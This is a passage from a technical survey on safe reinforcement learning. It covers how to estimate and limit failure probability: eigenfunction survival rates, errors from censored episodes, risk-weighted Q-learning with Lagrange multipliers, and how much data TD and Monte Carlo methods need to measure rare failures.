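After a few steps, both columns shrink by 1.85% per step, and the second stays at 81.5% of the first. EigenSafe measures this rate and this ratio. The method is built on an operator, a rule that turns one function of the state into another. The new function gives the old one's expected value at the next state, counting zero if the system has failed by then. Applying the operator t times to a function that is 1 in every safe state gives the probability of surviving t steps, so each application produces the next row of the table.

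A function that the operator merely rescales is an eigenfunction, and the scaling is its eigenvalue. Over long times the largest eigenvalue, λ, dominates, and

P(survive t steps from x) ≈ c · φ(x) · λᵗ,

where φ is the matching eigenfunction and c is a constant. In the example λ = 0.9815, and φ is 1 at normal pressure and 0.815 at high pressure. So λ describes the policy as a whole, while φ ranks the states under it. A system that loses a fraction 1 − λ per step lasts roughly 1/(1 − λ) steps, here about 54. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) used an eigenvalue in this way to work out how long two-legged walkers stay up on average under random disturbances, but it first had to divide the states into a mesh and compute the transition probabilities between them.

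Jang and colleagues learn λ and the eigenfunction from observed transitions, without a model. Their version of the eigenfunction, ψ(x, u), scores action u in state x. Training reduces the squared difference between ψ at the next state and action (or zero after a failure) and λ · ψ(x, u). Another term keeps the largest value of ψ near 1, because otherwise ψ = 0 everywhere would give zero error. Other eigenfunctions also satisfy the equation, but they take both positive and negative values, so an optional penalty on negative values discourages the network from learning them. The theory requires that the system can get from any safe state to any other, and that it doesn't move in rigid cycles.

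The approach avoids an arbitrary γ, but its score φ is only relative. Without the constant c, φ is not a probability, so the user can't compare it with ω. λ must also be extremely accurate to be useful, because an error in the fourth decimal place can greatly change the failure rate. Over 400 steps, about 33% of runs fail if λ = 0.999, and about 4% fail if λ = 0.9999.

Jang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with episodes of 200 or 400 steps. In one, a four-legged robot had to run without dropping a ball from a plate on its back. The agent maximised reward subject to a lower limit on λ, set very close to 1. Over four training runs per task, they found that their method balanced reward and time to failure better than two existing safe-learning methods and one that ignored safety, although in their introduction they describe the results as only comparable to modern baselines.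 The estimated λ rose towards 1 during training in all four tasks.

They also tested it on a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. The training data were 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failed ones. At each moment, a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations generated 50 actions, ψ scored them, and the arm carried out the one ranked tenth. This worked better than the same policy without ψ or a policy trained only on the successes. Taking the top-ranked action worked less well, apparently because the highest scores often went to actions unlike any in the data. Each setting had only 20 trials, so one trial changes a success rate by five percentage points. More than half of the demonstrations were failures, which was acceptable because spilling almonds does little harm. Jang and colleagues list the dependence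 on failure data as a limitation, and add that ψ may overestimate safety while the policy is still changing.

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, optimise the decay rate directly. An emergency controller learns to maximise log λ, assuming worst-case behaviour from the regular controller. The regular controller then minimises its average running cost, calculated as if the system never left the safe states.

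### Episodes that the clock cuts off

All of these measures can be wrong if the learner mistakes the end of a simulation for the end of the task. A simulation has to stop at some point, even if the task doesn't, so *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement-learning tasks, separates termination, where the state reached ends the episode, from truncation, where time has run out. There is nothing left to predict after termination, but a truncated agent could have carried on, so the learner should then use its estimate for the last state as the target.

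When estimating failure probabilities, it is a mistake to record a truncated episode as a safe ending, with a target of 0. Suppose every simulation of the machine with a 0.001 chance of failure per step stops after 100 steps. If the learner doesn't observe the clock and treats the cut-off as safe, undiscounted TD learning settles at a risk of 9.5%. With a cut-off after 10 steps, it settles at 1%. The machine is the same in both cases, so the estimate mostly reflects the simulator's cut-off. Discounting doesn't prevent this. With γ = 0.99 and a cut-off at 100 steps, the estimate is about 0.05 instead of 0.09.

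The error also affects what agents learn to do. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compared the two treatments in a grid world with two goals, and the agent that treated the time limit as a real ending failed to learn the best policy for a task with no time limit.

Statisticians call such cut-off observations right-censored, because the failure time is known only to lie beyond the end of the record. The standard treatment divides the number of failures by the number of observed steps instead of episodes. In 1,000 simulations of up to 100 steps, the machine fails about 95 times in about 95,200 observed steps, which gives the correct probability of 0.001 per step. If the probability varies over time, the learner estimates a hazard h(k), the probability of the event at step k if it hasn't happened before, and multiplies the factors 1 − h(k) to get the probability of survival. *Survival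 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network this way, though the event it predicts is reaching a goal. None of these methods can reveal what happens after the longest record, so if a bearing begins to wear out at step 101, simulations of 100 steps won't show it.

### Restoring the missing survival mass

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a related error in contrastive reinforcement learning, a method for teaching agents to reach goals, in *Arrive and Survive*. A network learns to distinguish places the agent reached later in the same run from places reached in other runs. The training procedure picks the later moment at random, using the same geometric distribution that underlies discounting. If a robot falls after ten steps, only those ten steps are available, and the usual procedure rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. A short run that ends in a fall then counts as much as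 a long stable one. In practice, the robots rushed to the goal and fell just after reaching it, or never learned to stay upright.

The rescaling discards the survival mass Z, the probability that the randomly chosen moment comes before any failure. Apart from one factor of γ, 1 − Z is the discounted failure probability. Li and colleagues restore Z in two places. They weight each training example by 1 − γᴸ, where L is the number of steps left before the run ended. With γ = 0.99, this weight is about 0.10 for ten steps and 0.63 for a hundred. They also add log Z to the score the agent uses to choose actions. Because the score is a logarithm, this amounts to multiplying the chance of reaching the goal by the chance of surviving.

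A small network learns Z from yes-or-no labels. For each label, the procedure draws a random horizon and records whether the robot was still upright at the end of it. When Li and colleagues replaced this Monte Carlo method with TD learning, the results were much worse on two of the tasks they tested and about as good on the others.

They compared the corrected method, Safe-CRL, with the original on 12 simulated tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, using five training runs for each. Average survival time rose in all 12. Some examples:

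| Task | Survival time, original | Survival time, Safe-CRL | Steps at goal, original | Steps at goal, Safe-CRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, open ground | 422 | 911 | 277 | 684 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 146 | 386 | 22 | 266 |
| Humanoid, large field of pitfalls | 112 | 647 | 8 | 474 |
| Small wheeled car | 465 | 550 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

The share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at least once rose in seven tasks and fell in five, so some of the gain in survival came with more cautious behaviour. Nearly all of the improvement came from the log Z term. When Li and colleagues repeated the open-ground humanoid task with smaller networks (16 layers instead of 64), weighting the examples raised survival from 114 steps to 146, adding log Z alone raised it to 397, and both together gave 413. These are large gains, but a humanoid that lasts 386 steps out of 1,000 on average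 is still falling over in most episodes. (Li and colleagues had made the ground slippery and weakened its joints to make falls more common.)

Safe-CRL does not solve the censoring problem. If the random horizon extends past the time limit and the robot hasn't fallen by then, Safe-CRL labels it as having survived. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can overestimate Z, and leave a correction to future work. With their settings, the effect is small early in an episode and large near its end. Fifty steps before the limit, about 60% of the random horizons run past it, compared with an average of about 10% over a whole episode without a fall. Shorter episodes or a γ closer to 1 would increase the bias.

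## Weighing reward against the probability of failure

Few users want the lowest possible failure probability, since the safest way to run a chemical plant is usually to switch it off. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore look for the policy π with

the highest V(x₀) subject to ρ(x₀) ≤ ω,

where x₀ is the starting state and ω is the risk threshold. They call a policy feasible if it meets the limit. If ω lies below the lowest risk that any policy can achieve, no policy is feasible, and the user has to accept more risk or change the plant.

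The limit can also cover several starting states. The agent then maximises the average value across them, but the risk must stay at or below ω in each one, so low risk in one state can't offset high risk in another.

### One score from two estimates

Q-learning maximises a single number, so Geibel and Wysotzki combine value and risk into one. Their agent keeps two estimates for each state and action, the value Q(x, u) and the risk ρ(x, u), and ranks its actions by

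Q_ξ(x, u) = ξ · Q(x, u) − ρ(x, u).

The weight ξ is zero or more. At ξ = 0, only the risk counts. As ξ grows, the value counts for more, until the risk matters only when choosing between actions of equal value.

In the earlier example of a vessel at high pressure, the usual valve setting had a risk of 0.217, and using emergency cooling once had a risk of 0.071. Suppose the usual setting also yields 3 tonnes more than emergency cooling. Its score is then 3ξ higher for value and 0.146 lower for risk, so the agent prefers it when ξ exceeds about 0.049.

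After each move, the agent updates both estimates from the same experience. It finds the action u* with the highest score in the next state x′, then moves Q(x, u) towards r + γQ(x′, u*) and ρ(x, u) towards the failure cost plus ρ(x′, u*). Both updates must use the same u*. If each estimate used its own best action, the agent would combine the value of a high-reward policy with the risk of a different, low-risk policy, and no single policy would have both.

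The algorithm also searches for ξ, so the user chooses the risk limit ω but not ξ. It starts at ξ = 0 and learns until it has roughly the least risky policy, from which the user can see whether the limit looks attainable. It then raises ξ by a small amount, learns again starting from the old estimates until the policy is stable, and compares the risk with ω. It stops when the risk in one of the starting states exceeds ω.

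### Why the weight amounts to a penalty

If reward and risk have the same discount factor, the score is the expected total of ξr, with 1 subtracted for each failure. Dividing by ξ doesn't change which policy is best, so the agent behaves as if it were maximizing r with a penalty of 1/ξ for each failure. In the vessel example, ξ = 0.049 corresponds to a penalty of about 20 tonnes.

Raising ξ from zero thus means starting with an infinite penalty and lowering it. Knox and colleagues suggested the opposite order for self-driving cars, because a harsh early penalty can teach an agent that still drives badly to stay parked. The advantage of Geibel and Wysotzki's order is that the agent learns the safest policy first. Another advantage over an ordinary penalty is that the algorithm can use its separate estimate of ρ to decide when to stop.

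For a fixed ξ and equal discount factors, the algorithm is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning with a modified reward, so its tabular form converges under the usual conditions. The true failure probability is undiscounted, so using it with equal discount factors requires an undiscounted reward too. The convergence guarantee then depends on episodes ending.

When reward and risk have different discount factors, their relative weight depends on how many steps away they are. Suppose ξ = 1, so the score is value minus risk, and the reward has a discount factor of 0.9 while the risk is undiscounted. If a bold action adds 0.10 to the value and 0.095 to the risk in the state where it is available, it raises the score there by 0.005, and the agent takes it. Evaluated from one step earlier, the gain in value is only 0.09, so the action lowers the score by 0.005. The best plan from the earlier state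 therefore excludes the bold action, but the agent takes it anyway when it reaches the later state.

Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture, but haven't proved, that if the agent can never return to a state, the estimates can still settle one by one, working back from the end, though perhaps on a policy that isn't the best. If the agent can return, a new choice in one state may change the best choice in a second, which then reverses the first, so the policy may keep changing. They saw such oscillations in preliminary experiments, though mostly between sensible policies. Discounting the risk in the same way as the reward prevents the oscillations but underestimates the risk.

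### The grid world

The first experiment uses a 6-by-6 grid with failure states along two edges. One goal lies beside the failure states and the other in the opposite corner. The agent can move in four directions, but with probability 0.21 it slips in one of the three directions it didn't choose. Reaching a goal earns 1, discounted by 0.9 per step, and failure has no penalty except that the agent can no longer reach a goal. The risk is undiscounted, and its limit is ω = 0.13 in every state.

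The least risky policy meets the limit in every state and has a mean value of 0.442. From some central squares, it takes the agent to the distant goal because the near one is too close to the edge. The policy with the highest value reaches 0.46 but exceeds the limit in two states. The algorithm stops at ξ = 0.64, with a policy between these two that meets the limit in every state.

There was little to gain here, since the safest and most rewarding policies differ in value by only about 4%. The discount factors for reward and risk were also unequal, so learning was not guaranteed to converge. Geibel and Wysotzki attribute its stability to the shrinking step size, which would eventually stop even an oscillating policy from changing. The algorithm also found the same policy when they discounted the risk during learning, which is more reassuring.

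### The feed tank

The second experiment uses the feed tank from the earlier sections, which has a real trade-off between reward and the probability of failure. In each of the 16 steps, the controller chooses an outflow between 0.55 and 1.05 and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference from the ideal outflow of 0.8. The tank's level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The inflow is noisy, and its average starts at 1.8, falls to 0.2 and then rises to 1.2.

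With a constant outflow of 0.8, the level would on average rise to 0.74 after four steps, and noise would push it over the upper limit by then in about 30% of runs. The average level would then fall to 0.32 after fourteen steps, not far above the lower limit. To be safer, the controller has to release more than 0.8 early and less later, and both changes reduce its reward.

Li, Wendt, Arellano-Garcia and Wozny (2002) had already solved this problem analytically. Their method needs a linear model of the tank and normally distributed inflows, and produces a fixed schedule of 16 outflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of controller ten times each and tested every trained controller in 1,000 runs. The closed-loop controller observes the time and the tank level. The open-loop controller observes neither the level nor the inflow, so it produces a fixed schedule, like the analytical method.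 The table gives the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow, so lower is better.

| Method | 80% reliability (ω = 0.2) | 90% reliability (ω = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical schedule | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, closed loop | 0.00758 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, open loop | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The closed-loop controller reduced the deviation by 38% at the looser limit and 59% at the stricter one. But unlike the analytical schedule, it could respond to the actual tank level, so the open-loop controller is the fairer comparison. The open-loop controller did 15% better than the analytical schedule at 80% reliability and 29% worse at 90%. Most of the closed-loop advantage therefore probably came from measuring the tank, although learning made the measurement easy to use.

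In these tests, the value and risk of the learned policies fluctuated as ξ increased, instead of rising smoothly as expected. Geibel and Wysotzki got better results by choosing the policy with the highest value among those whose estimated risk was below ω than by taking the largest allowed ξ. However, a policy can meet this limit because its risk was underestimated by chance, so the chosen policy needs a new test. Even with 1,000 runs, an estimated risk of 10% is accurate only to within about two percentage points.

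The full problem adds limits on the concentrations of two substances, which the controller can influence only through the outflow. The dynamics are no longer linear, and the inflow concentrations follow a distribution with two peaks. The algorithm still found a range of compromises between value and risk, but the lowest risk it reached was 0.062, so none of its policies met a 95% reliability requirement. Geibel and Wysotzki expected that measuring the inflows would lower the risk. A high risk at ξ = 0 can therefore result from inadequate sensors or training, and doesn't prove that the risk limit is impossible to meet.

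Neuneier and Mihatsch's method offered no such range even in the simpler problem, because the return of a constant outflow of 0.8 never varies.

### What a weighted sum can miss

Even with perfect estimates, a weighted sum can pass over the best feasible policy. Suppose there are only three policies and ω = 0.1:

| Policy | Value | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4ξ − 0.1 |
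| Bold | 1 | 0.2 | ξ − 0.2 |

The middle policy is the best one that meets the risk limit. It scores higher than the cautious policy only if ξ is above 0.25, and higher than the bold policy only if ξ is below about 0.17, so no ξ gives it the highest score. As ξ rises past 0.2, the highest-scoring policy changes from the cautious one to the bold one. The bold policy exceeds the risk limit, so the algorithm returns to the cautious policy, which has a value of 0, even though the middle policy has a value of 0.4.

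The agent can do better still by tossing a coin, then following the cautious policy on heads and the bold one on tails. This gives an average value of 0.5 at a risk of 0.1, more value than the middle policy achieves at the same risk. On a graph of value against risk, the middle policy lies below the straight line between the other two. A weighted sum can only select points that no such line passes above, so it can't select the middle policy. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) uses the term "mixed policy" for a policy that makes one random draw at the start and follows the result throughout.

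The optimal policy under a risk limit may have to be random, because the best deterministic policy may leave part of the permitted risk unused, and randomising lets the agent use exactly the amount allowed. Without a limit, some deterministic policy is always optimal, because a mixture of policies can't do better on average than the best policy in it. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a result by Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) that, with equal discount factors, a fixed starting state and a single limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions there.

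*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single decision in which only a randomised policy is optimal. One action has a cost of 0 and always fails. The other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the user requires a 25% chance of success, the lowest-cost policy takes each action with probability one half.

That policy meets the requirement by choosing actions that lead to failure half the time. Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot that had to reach its target with probability 0.6 while using little energy. Under the standard method, the robot sometimes abandoned the delivery and otherwise took a long, safe route. When they counted only the energy used in successful runs, the average for those runs fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

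Geibel and Wysotzki's tank control task creates a similar incentive. They give failure states a value of zero, the highest possible, so a run that fails incurs no further penalties. When the inflow is unusually high, a controller whose risk is below the permitted limit may earn a higher return by letting the tank overflow than by correcting the level.

Randomness has another drawback. In the three-policy example, the risk is 0.1 only before the coin is flipped. After tails, it is 0.2 for the whole episode, which people near the plant that day might not accept. Geibel and Wysotzki considered only deterministic policies, partly so that the agent would be predictable. That is a reasonable choice, but it can lower the value the agent achieves, as it does in this example.

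### Adjusting the penalty during learning

Most current methods adjust the penalty continually instead of increasing ξ in stages. They use the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(ρ(π) − ω),

where V(π) and ρ(π) are the value and risk from the start, and the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 plays the part of 1/ξ. The agent changes its policy to increase L. After each batch of experience, the algorithm also changes the multiplier:

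λ ← max(0, λ + α(estimated ρ − ω)).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the limit. The penalty rises when the risk is above ω and falls when it is below.

The search therefore runs in both directions while the policy is still changing. This saves a great deal of training because the search doesn't wait for learning to settle at each setting. But λ usually starts low, so the agent begins with a risky policy and becomes safer only after it has failed too often. Geibel and Wysotzki's search starts with the safest setting, which is more sensible for learning on a real plant, though the agent still has to explore before it knows which policy is safest.

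The three-policy example shows how the multiplier behaves. Let λ start at 0, let α be 1, and suppose the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. The bold policy is best while λ is below 5. Its risk exceeds the limit by 0.1, so λ rises by 0.1 per round and takes 50 rounds to reach 5. Above 5, the cautious policy is best. Its risk is 0.1 below the limit, so λ falls again. From then on, the agent keeps switching between the two policies.

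Averaged over these later rounds, the value is 0.5 and the risk is 0.1, the same as with the coin toss. The user can get this result by saving the policies from these rounds and drawing one at random for each episode. If the user keeps only the last policy, its risk is either 0 or twice the limit. A neural network that outputs action probabilities could learn the right mixture directly, but the update doesn't guarantee that it will converge to that mixture.

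The example also illustrates the duality gap, which is the difference between the value the multiplier method gives and the best value the allowed policies can achieve under the limit. Here the method gives 0.5. With only the three deterministic policies, the best achievable value is 0.4, so the gap is 0.1. Allowing coin tosses removes the gap. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, proved that, for a relaxed form of the probability limit, the gap becomes arbitrarily small if the class of policies is rich enough. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) closes the gap for limits with no end time by adding information to the state.

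The most commonly reported problem in practice is oscillation. To address it, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) used PID control, a technique from industrial controllers. The ordinary update responds only to the accumulated excess risk. PID control also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing, so the penalty can rise before much excess has built up. The method also divides the agent's objective by 1 + λ so that a large penalty doesn't cause huge changes to the policy (*CSPO*, 2026).

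PID control adds its own settings. *LOCU* (2026) tested it on a task with several cost limits, and only a narrow range of settings kept the costs steadily near them.

Geibel and Wysotzki suspected that a separate weight for each state would give better policies than a single ξ. Some recent methods do this with a neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a network tends to make the oscillations worse and can penalise safe states because they are close to dangerous ones. The paper proposes a more stable way to train it.

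### Limits on total cost and limits on probability

Most work on multipliers limits the expected total cost of an episode, which is not always the same as limiting the probability of failure. If the first failure ends the episode, the expected total cost is ρ, so the two limits are identical. If the episode continues, the total may count every step in an unsafe state. One policy might take ten unsafe steps in 1% of its runs, and another might take one unsafe step in 10% of its runs. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per run, but the second is ten times as likely to fail.

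Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a limit on the total can allow a violation in every run, as long as each is small. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to at most ω ensures that the probability of having any unsafe step is also at most ω. But this is stricter than necessary, since it rules out policies that rarely fail but stay unsafe for a long time when they do. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss of value is at most about ω times the multiplier of the stricter problem.

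Limiting the average amount of failure can keep the probability of failure low with little loss of return. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) simulated a battery on a small power network, where the total overload of the lines could exceed 0.3 in at most 15% of runs. Limiting the average overload to 0.045 guarantees this, because if more than 15% of runs exceeded 0.3, the average would exceed 0.045. This limit reduced the best possible return by about 0.2%, but the method based on it needed more data. It found no policy it could certify with up to 10,000 samples for each state and action, while Lu and Yi's method, which limits the probability directly, found the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000.

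### How well multipliers hold a limit on failure

Few studies have directly tested multipliers on a failure probability. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) ran one of the clearest tests in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*. Their own method can hand control to a trusted backup controller, and they compared it with two standard neural-network algorithms, PPO and TD3, each with an added multiplier. The agent failed if it didn't reach the goal within the episode. Each failure had a single undiscounted cost of 1, and the limit on the failure probability was 5%, so the agent had to succeed at least 95% of the time. They tested policies from three stages of training in 100 runs each. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

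| Task | Early | Middle | Late | Middle, without multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0 | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 97 | 96 | 100 | 90 |
| Underwater vehicle | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Treasure-collecting robot | 79 | 95 | 99 | 3 |

By the end of training, all four policies appear to meet the limit. With no failures in 100 runs, the true failure probability is probably below 3%, and with one failure it is probably below 5%. Earlier, two of the agents failed in nearly every run, so the multiplier did not keep them within the limit while they were learning.

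The late results are encouraging, since the agents failed in only 0% or 1% of runs when 5% was allowed. But a user would also want as much reward as the limit permits, and the experiment doesn't show whether a multiplier can achieve that while holding the risk near the limit. In these tasks the reward also favours reaching the goal, so there may have been little conflict between earning reward and avoiding failure. The policies for each task came from one training run, so the results don't show how often other training runs would break the limit.

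Pan and colleagues combined the two aims differently, but their method also overshot the required success rate. Their simulated hopping robot needed to reach its goal in only 50% of runs but did so in 94%. Requirements from 10% to 70% all gave high success rates, while requirements of 80% or more greatly increased the cost with little further gain. The threshold therefore influenced the result, but users could not use it to choose a particular level of risk.

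In all these experiments failure was common, at least early in training, so the learner had plenty of examples. A stricter limit makes the risk estimate used to update the multiplier unreliable. Suppose ω is 0.001, the true risk is exactly 0.001, and the algorithm updates λ after every 100 episodes. About nine batches in ten contain no failure, and each of them lowers λ by 0.001α. A batch with one failure has an estimated risk of 0.01 and raises λ by 0.009α. The changes cancel on average, but after many batches in a row without a failure, the penalty will have fallen although the plant is no safer. Malaniya and colleagues' version of TD3 with a multiplier avoids these jumps by taking the risk from a safety critic, a network trained to predict failure, but any error in the critic then affects the penalty.

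## How many failures a learner must see

A batch of 100 episodes is far too small to measure a risk of 1 in 1,000, and a short calculation gives the size it would need. A Monte Carlo estimate of the failure probability ρ is the number of failures divided by the number of episodes, N. Its variance is ρ(1 − ρ)/N, so its relative error (the standard deviation divided by ρ) is

√((1 − ρ)/(ρN)) ≈ 1/√(ρN).

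Since ρN is the expected number of failures, the relative error for a rare failure is about one over the square root of the number of failures seen. Four failures give an error of about 50%, 25 give 20%, and 100 give 10%. Safe episodes add almost nothing to the accuracy, but the learner must go through them to reach the failures. Seeing the 100 failures needed for a 10% error takes about a million episodes if ρ is 1 in 10,000, and 100 million if ρ is 1 in a million.

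A small absolute error would be much easier to achieve but much less useful. An estimate of zero is within 0.0001 of a true risk of 1 in 10,000, but the user can't tell from it whether the risk is above or below a threshold of 1 in 20,000.

If no failure has occurred, the learner can only put an upper limit on ρ. The probability that n episodes are all safe is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when ρ is about 3/n. So n episodes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that ρ is below about 3/n. A limit of 1% requires 300 safe episodes, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000. The calculation assumes a fixed policy, so an agent that is still learning would strictly have to restart the count every time its policy changes.

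Kalra and Paddock did this kind of calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the analysis. The 3/n rule gives the same number. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety.

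### A chain of four slips

TD learning also uses episodes that come close to failure, so it might need fewer failures. Suppose a walking robot falls only after four slips in a row. Each step has a 0.1 probability of a slip, and any step without one ends the episode safely. Before the first slip, the probability of a fall is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

If the learner replays its data until the TD estimates stop changing, the estimate for the first stage is the product of the four observed slip frequencies. If the robot starts 1,000 times at each stage and takes one step each time, each frequency has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Multiplying independent estimates roughly adds their relative variances, so the product has a relative variance of 0.036 and a relative error of 19%. This experiment takes 4,000 steps, while Monte Carlo needs about 278,000 episodes for the same relative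 error.

| | TD, equal starts at all four stages | TD, all starts at the first stage | Monte Carlo, all starts at the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes for a 19% error | 4,000 | 278,000 | 278,000 |
| Steps | 4,000 | 309,000 | 309,000 |
| Falls | 100 | 28 | 28 |

TD needs far fewer episodes here, but the robot falls more often, because a quarter of the episodes start one slip away from a fall. Starting at the last stage less often would help only a little. If the learner sees F falls from the last stage, the slip frequency there has a relative variance of about 0.9/F. Even if the learner knew the other three frequencies perfectly, it would need 25 falls for a 19% error, compared with 28 for Monte Carlo.

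The exception is a last step whose outcome is nearly certain. If the fourth slip had a probability of 0.99, the relative variance would be 0.01/F, and a few falls would be enough to estimate that probability. But the learner would still need many examples of the robot reaching the fourth stage, and on a real robot nearly all of them would end in falls.

As with the two-state vessel, TD gains nothing if every episode starts at the first stage. The visit counts then cancel when the frequencies are multiplied, leaving the Monte Carlo estimate. The saving therefore comes from starting episodes close to failure. That is easy in most simulators, but on real equipment someone would have to bring the machine close to failure repeatedly.

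### Dangers that many paths share

TD can also help when every episode starts normally, if different paths lead to the same states. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) gives the example of a shop that tests 100 web pages, all leading to one checkout page. Few visitors click through to the checkout, and few of those buy anything, so each page produces very few sales. TD estimates a page's sales rate by multiplying its click rate by the purchase rate at checkout, which it estimates using visitors from all 100 pages.

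Failures on different routes can happen at the same place. Suppose a delivery robot has 100 routes, and on each route it crosses the same icy ramp in 5% of its runs. It falls in 2% of crossings, so the risk on each route is 1 in 1,000. After 10,000 runs on every route, Monte Carlo estimates each route's risk from that route's 10 or so falls, with an error of about 32%. TD estimates the danger of the ramp from all 1,000 falls, which reduces the error for a single route to about 5%. TD still needs to see failures, but it can use failures from one route to estimate the risk of another.

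Cheikhi and Russo prove an exact rule for this gain. In large samples, the mean squared error of TD at a state s, divided by that of Monte Carlo, equals a weighted average over the states that can follow s. The quantity averaged is the share of visits to each of these states that came by way of s. States that often follow s, and those from which the outcome is most uncertain, get more weight. In the robot example, only 1% of the ramp crossings come from any one route, and the ratio is about 0.03. If no other path joins the one from s, the ratio is 1 and TD has no advantage.

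In simulated chains of 120 steps, with five states at each step, TD's mean squared error was about a fifth of Monte Carlo's. For the difference in value between two starting states, TD's error was up to 100 times smaller than Monte Carlo's. Once two paths meet, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels out of the difference. This is useful for an agent that only has to find the less risky of two actions, but less useful for checking a risk against ω, which requires the risk itself.

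Sharing data this way relies on the Markov property. If the robot carries heavier loads on some routes and so falls more often on the ramp, TD will overestimate the risk of the light routes and underestimate that of the heavy ones. Adding the load to the state removes this bias but leaves less data for each state. Cheikhi and Russo point out that a state that records the whole past removes the benefit of TD. This is a further drawback of recording every past outflow, as Geibel and Wysotzki did for their tank, because in a table two episodes with different histories would share no data.

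### Rare failures from short trajectories

The ratio of two errors doesn't show whether either error is small. Cheng and Weare prove a bound on TD's relative error itself, for a fixed policy and a finite number of states, n. Their data are M short trajectories, each starting from a state drawn from a distribution μ and stopping after τ steps or when the episode ends, whichever comes first.

They use least-squares TD, which processes all the data at once. For each state i, it calculates the fraction of trajectories from i that finished in each state j. It then solves the Bellman equation for ρ, using these fractions in place of the true transition probabilities. The method used for the four-slip chain is the case τ = 1. If τ is unlimited, every trajectory runs to the end of its episode, and the result is the Monte Carlo estimate.

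Short trajectories can help more than the standard theory of linear equations suggests. That theory covers the worst possible errors in the fractions, so it allows small errors to grow by a factor that increases with the length of a typical episode divided by τ. If episodes last a million steps and trajectories last one, errors that grew this much could make the estimates useless. Errors in observed frequencies are much more limited, because the variance of a frequency is at most proportional to the probability it estimates. The estimate for an unlikely transition therefore also has a small absolute error.

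Cheng and Weare's first theorem is a central limit theorem. For large M, the estimate for state i is approximately normally distributed around the true ρ(i) with variance σᵢ²/M. The relative error is therefore about σᵢ/(ρ(i)√M), and they show that

σᵢ²/ρ(i)² ≤ Σ S(k, ℓ) / (μ(k) Q(k, ℓ)²).

The sum runs over all pairs of different states (k, ℓ) where k is not an end state. S(k, ℓ) is the probability that a trajectory from k finishes in ℓ, and μ(k) is the share of trajectories that start in k. Q(k, ℓ) is the probability of getting from k to ℓ by any route before returning to k or ending the episode elsewhere. The bound is low if the data include enough starts in every state and there are good indirect routes between states. The bound doesn't include the length of an episode. For the four-slip chain with 4,000 steps, the bound is 21%, close to the true error of 19%.

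Under three assumptions, the second theorem bounds σᵢ²/ρ(i)² by a constant times n³, where n is the number of states. This bound holds even in problems where the corresponding quantity for Monte Carlo grows exponentially with n.

- Every state that isn't an end state must be the starting point of a reasonable share of the trajectories, at least some fixed fraction of 1/n.
- If one deletes all transitions with a probability below some threshold c, it must still be possible to get from every such state to every other state, including the end states. The threshold must not shrink as n grows.
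- Long jumps within one trajectory must be very unlikely. Their probability has to fall at least as fast as a bell curve as the distance increases, where distance means the number of likely transitions between the two states.

The second assumption, which matters most for failures, is that a failure is rare because it takes a series of fairly likely bad steps. If a seemingly healthy vessel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of bursting at each step because of a hidden crack, no such series leads to the burst. TD then has to learn from the bursts themselves, as Monte Carlo does.

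In *Machine learning kinetics from molecular dynamics data*, Weare and Dinner (2026) attribute one factor of n in the n³ to each state getting fewer starts as the number of states grows, and the other two to the number of pairs in the sum. In the kind of problem they consider, ρ falls exponentially as n grows, so the bound grows only as the cube of log(1/ρ). If ρ drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, log(1/ρ) doubles and the bound rises eightfold, while Monte Carlo needs 1,000 times as many episodes.

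However, the constant in front of n³ can be enormous. It includes the factor exp((log c)²/β), where β measures how quickly long jumps become unlikely. With β = 1, this factor is about 200 for c = 0.1 and more than a billion for c = 0.01. The true error may be far below the bound, but a designer can't work out how much data to collect from the theorem alone.

### The experiments

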